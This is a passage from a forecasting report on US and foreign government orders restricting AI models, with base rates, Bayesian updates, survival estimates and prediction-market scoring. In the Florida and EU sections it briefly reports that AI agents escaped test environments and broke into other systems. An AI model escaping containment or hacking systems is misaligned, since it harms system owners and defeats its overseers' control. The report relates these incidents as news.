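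The signals also pointed towards other measures. The 2 June order lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier" models and creates a process for developers to submit them voluntarily before release (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). Trump had cancelled another version more than a week earlier. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the one he signed was narrower and did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. On 6 June a presidential memorandum let the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly clashed with its policy. A careful reader in the second week of June would have expected Anthropic to lose federal contracts and its next models to go through voluntary tests. A binding order against a model already on sale to the public would,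 if anything, have looked less likely than in May.

The testing order also applied to OpenAI and Google, and neither is known to have received a letter. Only the Pentagon quarrel was specific to Anthropic, and the administration denies that the quarrel played any part. It might have justified a somewhat higher estimate for Claude than for rival models, but not a confident forecast.

### Measures that officials discussed and never issued

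Officials have often considered restricting Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four measures that they weighed in 2025, all of which colleagues who opposed new regulation killed. With two other cases, the list is:

| Proposal | When officials considered it | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List | 2025 | Shelved |
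| Issue a security advisory discouraging use of Chinese labs' technology | 2025 | Shelved |
| Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | 2025 | Shelved |
| Use the supply-chain rules against Chinese open-weight models | Summer 2025 | Shelved in draft |
| Add DeepSeek to the Entity List | Approved in 2025 | Approved but unpublished |
| Impose sanctions, a trade blacklist or a cloud ban on makers of Chinese open-weight models | Summer 2026 | Dropped for now |

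The DeepSeek case is the most striking because officials had almost finished the process of listing the company. Stan (2026) notes in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a committee of several departments normally approves a company shortly before Commerce lists it. A senior State Department official had already accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Yet Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that publishes the list, has avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of a clash with Beijing, according to the Reuters report in Aaj TV. When Commerce resumed additions in November 2026, it still left DeepSeek out. Formal approval is much stronger evidence of a coming listing than a leak, but DeepSeek's approval has not led to one in at least eleven months.

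An order is still possible even though none followed the six proposals. The usual correction adds half a success and half a failure, which gives 0.5 / 7, or 7%. But the same few officials and the same truce with China affected several of the proposals, so they are not independent. Counting the 2025 proposals as one episode and the summer of 2026 as another gives 0.5 / 3, or 17%. Both figures are rough estimates of how often a discussed measure is adopted.

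The list is less useful than it looks because Axios published the four proposals of 2025 about a year after they had failed, too late to serve as warnings. Most of the proposals also would not have settled the model question even if officials had adopted them, because the question excludes Entity List additions, non-binding advisories and general rules for a category of models. Only sanctions or a cloud ban aimed at a named developer could have met its criteria.

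Axios's sources also say an Entity listing effectively cuts off American access, although Zhipu's listing did not do so. The effect would depend on whether American cloud companies dropped a listed developer out of caution.

The measures the government did adopt covered its own purchases. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a section that bars the Pentagon from acquiring or using AI from DeepSeek, with waivers for some research and security work. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, urged Lutnick in July to extend such bans to more Chinese models and to contractors across the whole government.

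A source told Axios that the real campaign against Chinese models was "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes a similar prediction from Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI. He thinks officials need only create enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies stop using the models. If an American bank dropped its Chinese model because its lawyers were worried about that risk, a question about binding orders would still resolve no.

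### Chinese models since July 2026

On 14 July a senior White House official did not rule out executive action on open-source models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Around the same time Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, caught up with the best American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

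The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of *New York Times* reporting, says that Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated the options for weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became the public face of the opposition. The administration then backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before a visit by President Xi in September.

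The administration's review framework, settled in early August, does not restrict Chinese models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer told Axios that officials were still negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately.

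No federal order against a Chinese model has become public since then. Commerce acted on computing power instead, announcing the rule on chips in overseas data centres on 16 November and listing Megaspeed a week later. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Like the unpublished DeepSeek listing, that remark suggests that the truce determines the timing of restrictions.

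Two changes weaken the opposition to a ban. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Axios counts among the key voices against restrictions, has left, and Huang resigned from Nvidia in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The chip rule, however, may delay the next alarm over Chinese models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has already missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Kimi K3 set off the last round of discussion about a ban, so fewer strong Chinese releases should mean fewer such discussions.

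### Updating on a report

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of news should move a forecast. Its simplest version uses *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 30% is the same as odds of 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. The rule is

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of seeing a given piece of news if an order is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if no order is coming.

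Suppose a newspaper reports that Commerce is drafting a letter about a named model, and the forecaster starts from 30%, the estimate from US orders against AI models alone. The forecaster thinks such a report would appear in 40% of cases where an order was coming and in 20% of cases where none was. The ratio is 2, and the update takes two steps:

1. The odds become 0.43 × 2 = 0.86.
2. The probability becomes 0.86 / (1 + 0.86) = 46%.

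The ratio of 2 is a judgement, because no record of leaks is long enough to measure it and the only federal order so far came without a leak. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. The same report would raise a probability of 15% to 26%.

Judgements for other kinds of news might look like this:

| News about a named model or its developer | Likelihood ratio (a judgement) | Starting from 15% | Starting from 30% |
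|---|---|---|---|
| Officials have discussed a ban | 1.1 | 16% | 32% |
| A cabinet secretary floats sanctions in public | 1.5 | 21% | 39% |
| Officials are drafting an order | 2 | 26% | 46% |
| The developer confirms that officials have told it to withdraw the model | 20 | 78% | 90% |

Reports of only discussion have a low ratio because they appear whether or not an order is coming. A source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. At one every four months, the model question's window of 1.07 years would contain about 3.2 ideas. If each had a 50% chance of reaching the press, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.5^3.2 = 89% even with no order coming. Even if an order were certain to produce a report, the ratio would be only 1 / 0.89 = 1.12.

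Forecasters can also mistake repeated reports for separate evidence. Aaj TV and Stan both pass on the same Reuters report about DeepSeek, and both articles in The Decoder summarise other outlets. A forecaster who started at 15% and applied a likelihood ratio of 2 to each of two articles repeating the same report would reach 41% instead of 26%.

Even a good warning may come too late to be much use. A forecaster who saw a developer confirm a demand to withdraw its model could revise the forecast within minutes, but in June a customer would have had only hours to find another supplier. Customers who need continuous access therefore have to decide on a backup before there are warning signs.

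### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Adults in Florida could still use ChatGPT under the injunction, although the headline of Dominican Republic Post's *Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI's ChatGPT over safety issues* (2026) suggests a shutdown. The state wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop giving it human traits, advertising it as safe or reliable, and prompting users to carry on after it has answered them. It also wants OpenAI to stop developing its models until a third party approves the guardrails.

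Uthmeier cited Altman's warning to the UN Security Council that humanity could "lose control of the future of AI". The new filing also mentions reports that AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and an Australian health database. Companies' safety statements and disclosures can therefore become evidence for restricting the companies.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) dates from 1 June, but the case spent part of the summer in federal court. In September a federal judge found no federal jurisdiction over the state's consumer-protection claims and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). No ruling on the injunction has come to light in the ten weeks since Uthmeier asked for it. Judges tend to act faster when they see an emergency, so the delay makes an early order slightly less likely.

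According to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026), if Uthmeier wins, OpenAI could change ChatGPT only in Florida, withdraw some services there or make the changes nationwide. OpenAI launched a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August, so it should be able to restrict minors without shutting out adults. A ban on developing new models would affect customers everywhere, not just in Florida, but through models that OpenAI had not yet released.

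As a state case, the suit barely affects the model question.

### The planned European investigations

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reports that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act.

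An investigation of this kind has no direct effect on access to Claude or ChatGPT, and it is a weak sign that Europeans will lose that access. It concerns what happened during tests, so the natural remedy is better containment. The Commission's procedures are also slow. The chance of an EU-wide restriction on either company's models before 2028 is perhaps 2 or 3%. That figure is a judgement, and a second break-in that started from a model on sale would justify a much higher one.

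### The White House accord and the new Congress

On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

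The audits could make orders either less or more likely. An auditor who finds a fault gives officials and the company a chance to fix it privately, and in June they had only a few hours to try. But Lutnick's letter followed a report by outside researchers, and auditors will write more such reports. Because the accord is voluntary, officials who want to force a company to act on an audit will still need a letter. A company missing the December deadline or clashing with its auditor would be a more useful warning than another story about officials discussing bans.

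Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would need Trump's signature. A new law would not count toward the model question, which excludes acts of Congress, but it could give agencies clearer powers to issue orders.

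Subpoenas matter more directly because they could reveal private letters. In June, four House members asked Lutnick whether any other developer had received a letter like Anthropic's, and a committee with subpoena power could demand an answer. Subpoenas would make an order more likely to become public in time to count, but the prospect of disclosure may also make officials more reluctant to sign one on weak evidence.

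### Stronger hacking abilities

Officials acted in June because they thought a model's hacking skills were dangerous in foreign hands. Developers have since released stronger models, so more models now have such skills. The 15% estimate doesn't account for this, because it is based on a count of US orders that starts with ChatGPT's release, long before any model was as capable as Mythos.

The spread of these abilities also makes an order less useful. Klare notes that experts soon saw that other companies, including some in China, had or would have abilities similar to those of Mythos. If foreigners can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good, cutting them off from an American one protects little and sends customers to a competitor. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese rivals win foreign markets. Officials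 seem to have accepted this argument, since they withdrew the June order within weeks and have not publicly issued a similar one since.

### Before release or after it

Stronger models and alarming incidents make some form of government intervention more likely. The voluntary review, the accord and the staged launch of GPT-5.6 make it more likely that officials will intervene before a model goes on sale, in which case no deployed model is restricted. To separate these effects, a forecaster can split the chance of an order against an American model into three parts. Based on the past record, that chance was about 12%.

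| | Past record | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials become seriously worried about an American model | 40% | 60% |
| The worry arises after release | 75% | 55% |
| Officials respond with a binding order | 40% | 40% |
| **Order against a deployed American model** | **12%** | **13%** |
| **Worry that arises before release** | **10%** | **27%** |

All of the inputs are judgements. Those in the first column were chosen to multiply to 12%, and those in the second show how they might have changed. In this example, the chance that officials worry about a model before release almost triples, while the chance of an order after release hardly changes. Someone could correctly see that Washington was intervening more often and still badly overestimate the chance of an order after release.

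The chance of an order depends most on how many problems the review catches before release. If 75% of worries still arise after release, the chance is 18%. If only 30% do, it is 7%. Fable 5 is a reason to estimate higher than 7%, because the government issued an order after it had reportedly approved the model's release. Outside researchers keep looking for bypasses once a model is public, and they will find some that a review of up to 30 days missed.

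The review is also hard to monitor. The White House does not plan to publish its framework, according to Axios, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear how officials would implement or enforce the framework. A delayed launch may be the only public sign that officials objected to a model, and companies delay launches for many other reasons.

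For foreign models, the past record gave about 4%. The departures of Krishnan and Huang push that up, while the truce with China holds it down. A likelihood ratio of 1.25 raises it to 5%, and together with the 13% for American models that makes

1 − (0.87 × 0.95) = 17%

for the model question. The increase from 15% is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. If the truce collapsed, the chance for Chinese models would deserve a larger change than any made here, because officials already have proposals that they shelved to protect it.

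## Estimating how long a restriction lasts

The 17% estimate for the model question is the probability that an order comes at all, whether the ban lasts 14 hours or six years. For many customers, the length of a ban matters more than whether one occurs. A software team can wait out a ban that lasts a weekend, but after three months it will have moved to another model.

### When a restriction starts and ends

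The lengths below run from the day an order took effect to the day the government lifted, suspended or stopped enforcing it. Users often regain access later. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own platform the day after the June controls ended, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came back only for government-approved organisations based in the United States. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing were therefore still waiting after the legal restriction ended.

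A restriction can also start weeks before it becomes public. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security signed an order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, but it published the order only on 20 October, 88 days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A similar order kept the software company Acronis out of intelligence contracts from 11 July 2025 and became public on 18 September, 69 days later, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). Both orders concern the government's own purchases, so neither belongs in a count of public restrictions. But a private letter as short-lived as Lutnick's could begin and end within a similar delay, so public records probably miss some short restrictions.

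### Eighteen restrictions

The table combines the seven AI orders with eleven of the best-known restrictions on other software. Each was binding, took effect and applied to named products or suppliers. A plus sign marks a restriction that was apparently still in force on 5 December 2026.

| Restriction | Began | Days | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, TikTok | January 2025 | 1 | The President paused enforcement |
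| Nepal, 26 social platforms | September 2025 | 5 | The government gave way to protests |
| Philippines, Grok | January 2026 | 5 | The company added safeguards |
| Malaysia, Grok | January 2026 | 12 | The company added safeguards |
| France, TikTok in New Caledonia | May 2024 | 14 | The government lifted it as riots eased |
| US, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 18 | The company added a filter and made commitments |
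| Iraq, Telegram | November 2026 | 19+ | |
| Indonesia, Grok | January 2026 | 22 | The company made written commitments |
| Italy, ChatGPT | March 2023 | 29 | The company met most demands |
| Brazil, X | August 2024 | 39 | The company obeyed the court |
| US, chip-design software for China | May 2025 | 40 | The two governments made a trade deal |
| Italy, Replika | February 2023 | 140 | The regulator suspended it on conditions |
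| Nigeria, Twitter | June 2021 | 223 | The company agreed to terms |
| Italy, DeepSeek | January 2025 | 674+ | |
| US, Kaspersky | July 2024 | 868+ | |
| US, Tornado Cash | August 2022 | 956 | The Treasury withdrew it after losing in court |
| Russia, Facebook | March 2022 | 1,737+ | |
| India, TikTok and other Chinese apps | June 2020 | 2,350+ | |

Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction* lists the Philippine restriction as lasting from 16 to 21 January. ContentAsia gives the same dates, so The Biggish's date of 23 January is probably wrong for the Philippines.

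The eleven cases from outside AI are famous, and a ban is more likely to become famous the longer it lasts. The restrictions in the table therefore tend to last longer than internet shutdowns in general, nearly all of which end within a month.

### The survival estimate

Five of the 18 restrictions have no end date. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses such cases without guessing when they will end. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

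For each day on which a restriction ends, the forecaster calculates the share of restrictions under observation that did not end that day, then multiplies the daily shares together. If *n* restrictions are under observation just before a given day and *d* of them end on it, the share is 1 − *d*/*n*. An unfinished restriction counts in *n* for as long as it has been observed, then drops out without counting as an ending.

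For the 18 restrictions, the calculation goes like this:

1. Six ended by day 18, which leaves 12 of 18, or 67%.
2. The Iraqi block on Telegram had lasted 19 days by 5 December, so it drops out after day 19 and leaves 11 under observation.
3. One of the 11 ended on day 22 and one of the remaining 10 on day 29. The share still in force after 30 days is 0.667 × 10/11 × 9/10 = 55%.
4. Two more ended on days 39 and 40, which brings the share after 90 days to 0.545 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 42%.
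5. Two more ended on days 140 and 223, so the share after 365 days is 0.424 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 30%.

| Still in force after | All 18 restrictions | 95% margin of error | Only the 13 that ended | The seven AI orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 55% | 31% to 78% | 38% | 29% |
| 90 days | 42% | 19% to 66% | 23% | 29% |
| 365 days | 30% | 8% to 52% | 8% | 14% |

Leaving out restrictions that are still in force mostly removes long ones, because the longer a restriction lasts, the more likely it is to still be in force when someone counts. Five of the 18 restrictions here are still in force, and four of those have already lasted 22 months or more. Without these five, the estimated share of restrictions that last a year is only 8%, while the better estimate is 30%. The median is 22 days without them and 39 days with them.

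The estimate is also useful once a restriction has begun. A new restriction has a 30% chance of lasting a year, but one that has already lasted 90 days has a 71% chance of reaching a year (0.303 / 0.424). Governments and companies that can settle usually do so in the first six weeks.

The margins of error are wide, and they still understate the uncertainty because the calculation treats the three linked bans on Grok as independent cases.

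### What predicts the length

| Group | Cases | Ended | Length of those that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly domestic developers | 2 | 2 | 18 and 40 days |
| Foreign developer | 15 | 10 | 1 to 223 days |
| A demand the company could meet | 11 | 9 | 5 to 223 days |
| An objection to the owner or its home country | 4 | 1 | 1 day |

Tornado Cash is in neither of the first two groups because it had no clear nationality. The New Caledonia block, the chip-design letters and Tornado Cash are in neither of the last two groups because officials neither objected to an owner nor made a demand that the company could settle alone. Russia's block on Facebook is in the last group, but this is a judgement call because Russian officials also complained about how the company treated state media.

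What the regulator demands looks like the best guide to how long a restriction will last. DeepSeek is a useful comparison because two privacy regulators acted against it within about two weeks of each other. In South Korea, it agreed to pause downloads. Downloads resumed after 72 days, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and accepted part of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily. In Italy, it denied that EU law applied to it, and the order against it has lasted 22 months. The Korean pause was a requested restriction, so it isn't among the 18.

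DeepSeek may have had little reason to settle with Italy's privacy regulator, since a company that loses few users to an order has little need to get it lifted. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reports that DeepSeek only partly obeyed the order. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked.

Both domestic cases ended within six weeks, but two cases are too few to show that domestic developers generally get shorter restrictions. Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to settle. Bove points out that the company was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry that the government could switch off its models.

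Customers with influence may also shorten a restriction. In June the approved companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. Chinese users of the chip-design software had their government to bargain for them. Influence matters more than the number of users, since India's ban on TikTok cut off far more people and is still in force.

Italy's treatment of ChatGPT and Replika also seems to fit this pattern. The Garante gave OpenAI its list of conditions 12 days after the order. It took 140 days to give one to Luka, Replika's much smaller developer, although Luka had asked it to lift the order on 31 March and again on 26 April. But Luka may have waited longer because it did not promise to end sexual conversations for Italian users until 14 June. The Garante suspended the order eight days later.

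### How restrictions end

Of the 13 restrictions that ended, eight ended after the company met demands or reached terms with officials. Three ended when the government backed down or no longer saw a need for them, one ended in a deal between governments, and one ended because of a court ruling. None expired on a set date.

Judges ended only one of the 13 restrictions in the table, but this understates their influence. They often block an order before it takes effect, as they did with the 2020 bans on TikTok and WeChat, and the table excludes those orders. Lawsuits against restrictions already in force are slow. Tornado Cash's users waited 956 days, while companies that negotiated typically waited less than a month.

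A negotiated end to a restriction can be temporary. RSIS describes the bans on Grok as conditional, and Indonesia's ministry can restore its ban if it finds new violations, according to The Biggish. Iraq announced in May 2026 that it planned to restore Telegram, but on 16 November it ordered a new block and gave the operator 30 days to resolve its legal standing, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Orders Telegram Access Block With 30-Day Compliance Deadline*. A customer who regains access should not assume that the risk has returned to its old level.

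### The share of time under restriction

A simple approximation combines how often restrictions come with how long they last:

share of time under restriction ≈ yearly rate × average length in years

One US order in four years gives an average rate of (1 + 0.5) / 4.0, or about 0.37 a year. If each order lasted 18 days, as the June one did, the share would be

0.37 × 18 / 365 = 1.8%

or about 2%, which is nearly seven days a year. This approximation works only when restrictions are rare and short. In full, the share is *rD* / (1 + *rD*), where *r* is the yearly rate of new orders while none is in force and *D* is the average length in years. At 0.37 orders a year lasting two years each, the short version gives 74% and the full one 43%.

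The 2% is the share of time that some American restriction is in force. For one family of models, such as Claude, the rate is about 0.09 orders a year and the share is about 0.5%. The 17% estimate for the model question also uses older records and present conditions. It implies about 0.17 orders a year and a share of just under 1% for all models together.

The formula requires the average length of a restriction, which can be much higher than the median. The seven AI orders have a median of 22 days but an average of at least 129, because Italy's ban on DeepSeek has lasted so long. At 0.37 orders a year, an average of 129 days would give a share of about 12% under the full formula.

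The same effect means that a less likely order can matter more to users. The 17% combines a 13% chance of an order against an American model with a 5% chance of one against a foreign model. If the first lasts 29 days, the average of the two domestic cases, and the second lasts a year, the expected time under restriction is 0.13 × 29 ≈ 4 days for American models and 0.05 × 365 ≈ 18 days for foreign ones.

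### Whether to keep a second supplier

A restriction stops harming a customer once the customer has finished moving to another model. If moving takes three months, a three-year restriction does no more damage than a three-month one.

The business in the earlier example would lose about $24,000 a day without its model and could keep a second supplier ready for $20,000 a year. Its chance of losing access in a given year was 6% if it was foreign and 3% if it was American. The table assumes that the second supplier would prevent the whole loss and that a new restriction would last as long as one of the seven AI orders, chosen at random.

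| Time needed to move without preparation | Average days lost per restriction | Expected yearly loss, foreign customer | Expected yearly loss, American customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 30 days | 21 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| 90 days | 38 | $55,000 | $27,000 |

The second supplier is worth its cost to the foreign customer if moving would take a month or more. It is worth its cost to the American customer only if moving would take about three months, and that result depends on the two long Italian cases. If every restriction lasted 18 days, the American customer's expected loss would be at most $13,000, and the second supplier wouldn't be worth its cost.

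ERP Today's *US Order to Halt Access to Anthropic Models* recommends fallback models and systems that work with several suppliers. The easiest fallback in June was an older Claude model, but that would not help if an order covered the whole company. A second American supplier might not help either if officials were worried about every model of similar ability. A foreign customer who fears such a broad order could keep a downloaded open-weight model, though it would probably be less capable.

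## How well markets and expert surveys have predicted technology regulation

A *prediction market* sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 57 cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 57%. These prices are a useful check on the 17% estimate for the model question because traders may know things that a count of past orders leaves out. Expert panels and forecasting websites can serve the same purpose. The check works much better for how long a restriction will last than for whether one will start. Hundreds of people bet on when Fable 5 would return, but there seems to have been no earlier betting on whether it would be withdrawn.

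### Before the letter

No known market or published forecast from before 12 June addressed an order against a deployed model. Polymarket opened its first contracts on the Fable 5 restriction on 13 June. According to Struct's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), 370 people soon traded $53,000 on when Americans would get the model back. A companion question about when the government would lift the directive started with 14 traders and $334 (Struct, 2026).

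Bets on Anthropic's value were the closest thing to an earlier signal. When the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, traders cut their estimate of its value at a stock market listing from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then restored it within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. The traders were right that the designation wouldn't ruin the company, which was worth nearly a trillion dollars by June. But a valuation reflects everything that might happen to a company, and an 18-day ban hardly changes it, so those prices could have been accurate without helping anyone predict Lutnick's letter.

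Exchanges open a contract when enough people are interested in the question, which for a new kind of government action is usually after the first case. Forecasters therefore usually have no market price before the first case, when they would most like one. After that case, people may pay too much attention to it.

### Scoring the Fable 5 prices

Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the controls ended, as Anthropic announced and Bove confirmed. The table compares earlier prices with that result. Briefs' *Traders Bet Anthropic Gets Its AI Model Back By July* (2026) gives the access prices for 16 June, and Kalshi published its own for 17 June. The prices on the directive come from CryptoSlate, and the remaining Polymarket prices come from Orrery. A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

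| Date | Contract | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | Kalshi, access before 1 July | 58% | No | 0.34 |
| 16 June | Polymarket, access by 1 July | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| 16 June | Polymarket, directive lifted by 30 June | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
| 17 June | Polymarket, directive lifted by 30 June | 29.5% | Yes | 0.50 |
| 17 June | Kalshi, access before 1 July | 57% | No | 0.32 |
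| 17 June | Kalshi, access before 10 July | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| 17 June | Kalshi, access before 17 July | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| 24 June | Polymarket, access by 26 June | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| 24 June | Polymarket, access by 30 June | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| 24 June | Polymarket, access by 1 July | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| 24 June | Polymarket, access by 17 July | 88% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 30 June | Polymarket, access by 3 July | 24% | Yes | 0.58 |

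Kalshi's three prices on 17 June have an average Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who only looked up past cases. By 17 June the restriction had lasted five days. Of the five earlier orders against AI services that had lasted longer than that, one ended by day 18, two by day 27 and three by day 34, which would have suggested probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% for Kalshi's three deadlines. Those forecasts average 0.19, slightly worse than the traders' score. However, all three contracts depended on the date the restriction ended, so this is a single test.

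The 57% price scored badly because Anthropic reopened the model a few hours after the contract's deadline. If it had reopened the model on the evening of 30 June, Kalshi's average score would have been 0.12. Expecting the ban to end around the end of the month would have served someone planning in mid-June well, even though the contract for that date lost.

Traders were less accurate about how the ban would end. On 17 June they gave a 57% chance that Americans would have access before July, but only a 29.5% chance that the government would lift the directive by then. The gap makes sense only if they saw a large chance that Anthropic would start checking nationality and let Americans back in while the ban on foreigners stayed. Instead, Lutnick withdrew the controls first, and everyone got access together. The 29.5% came from a very small market, with about $1,900 available to trade against.

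Price differences between exchanges are easy to misread because contract terms can differ. Briefs described Polymarket's traders as "even more sure" than Kalshi's because a return by 1 July was priced at 67% on Polymarket and 58% on Kalshi. But only Polymarket's contract included 1 July itself, so the two groups could have agreed completely.

### Large swings in the price

Polymarket's price for a return of access by 1 July was 67% on 16 June, about 28% on 23 June and 65% a day later. On 30 June, a new contract on a return by 3 July stood at about 24%, and its price rose about 75 points the next day, according to Orrery. A return by 1 July would also count as a return by 3 July, so if traders priced the two consistently, they gave the earlier date at most about a 24% chance on 30 June.

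Sensible forecasts can move a lot, but there is a limit to how much they should move on average. If each new price reflects all the available information, traders can't predict which way it will go next. The squared movements from the first price *p* to the final 0 or 1 should then add up, on average, to

*p* × (1 − *p*)

because the total movement is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this property in 2021 to test whether people overreact to news. Starting from 67%, the expected total is 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22. The actual movements were

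0.39² + 0.37² + 0.41² + 0.76² = 1.03

or nearly five times as much. Well-behaved prices would do this at most about one time in five, so the path suggests overreaction without proving it.

The 24% price is the weakest point in this calculation. It may be little more than an opening quote, because the contract's price history begins at 11 am Washington time on 30 June. Without it, the movements total 0.41, just under twice the expected amount. Still, 24% looks low, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported on 27 June that officials might lift the limits within days and that several agencies had cleared the model, although the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not. A reader of that article could have profited by betting against the traders, at least for a few hours.

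### Prices on the next order

Polymarket opened a contract in early July on whether the US government would remove public access to another major AI model before the end of 2026. Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026) reports a price of 44% on 4 July. The contract pays out if any formal federal action leads a company to withdraw a leading model from the American public, even briefly, so it counts over-compliance like that seen in June.

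To compare 44% with the estimate for the model question, a forecaster has to put both on the same timescale. The contract had 180 days left, or 0.494 years, so the implied hazard rate is

−ln(1 − 0.44) / 0.494 = 1.17 orders a year

That rate gives a 71% chance over the model question's 1.07 years, more than four times the 17% estimate. The contract is also harder to satisfy in one important way, because an order that cut off only foreigners wouldn't count unless the company shut out Americans too.

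On 4 July, the simple formula for one US order since ChatGPT's release would have given an 18% chance for the rest of the year. Starting the count with the preview of Mythos in April gives about 1.5 orders a year and a 52% chance over the same period, which is closer to the traders' 44%. The traders had just seen the ban, so they probably shared the hindsight bias in that start date, but they may also have been reacting to the limits on GPT-5.6 and a sense that officials had found a new tool.

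No qualifying action has become public in the five months since. The chance of five months without an order is 61% at a rate of 1.17 orders a year and 93% at the model question's rate of 0.17. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5 in favour of the lower rate. This is weak evidence, about as strong as a cabinet secretary publicly floating sanctions is in the other direction. If the year ends without an order, the Brier score will be 0.19 for the 44% forecast and 0.03 for the simple formula's 18%.

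Two narrower contracts show how rough these prices were. Traders gave a 31% chance to the removal of another Anthropic model (Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?*) and 22% to the removal of a Chinese one (Orrery's *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model*). If those were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.69 × 0.78 = 46%. That is above the 44% for any major developer, even before counting OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, and the administration had just limited the launch of OpenAI's newest model. People had traded only $24.63 on the Chinese contract, so its price reflects the opinion of one or two people.

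### Four earlier fights over technology

The June ban was one event, and a record of market accuracy needs more. Four earlier disputes have clear outcomes:

- **The TikTok ban.** Officials or Congress set nine deadlines between 2020 and 2026, and users lost access at one of them, for 14 hours.
- **A US ban on DeepSeek.** Polymarket ran a question on it in 2025. The government barred the app from some official devices and never banned it for the public.
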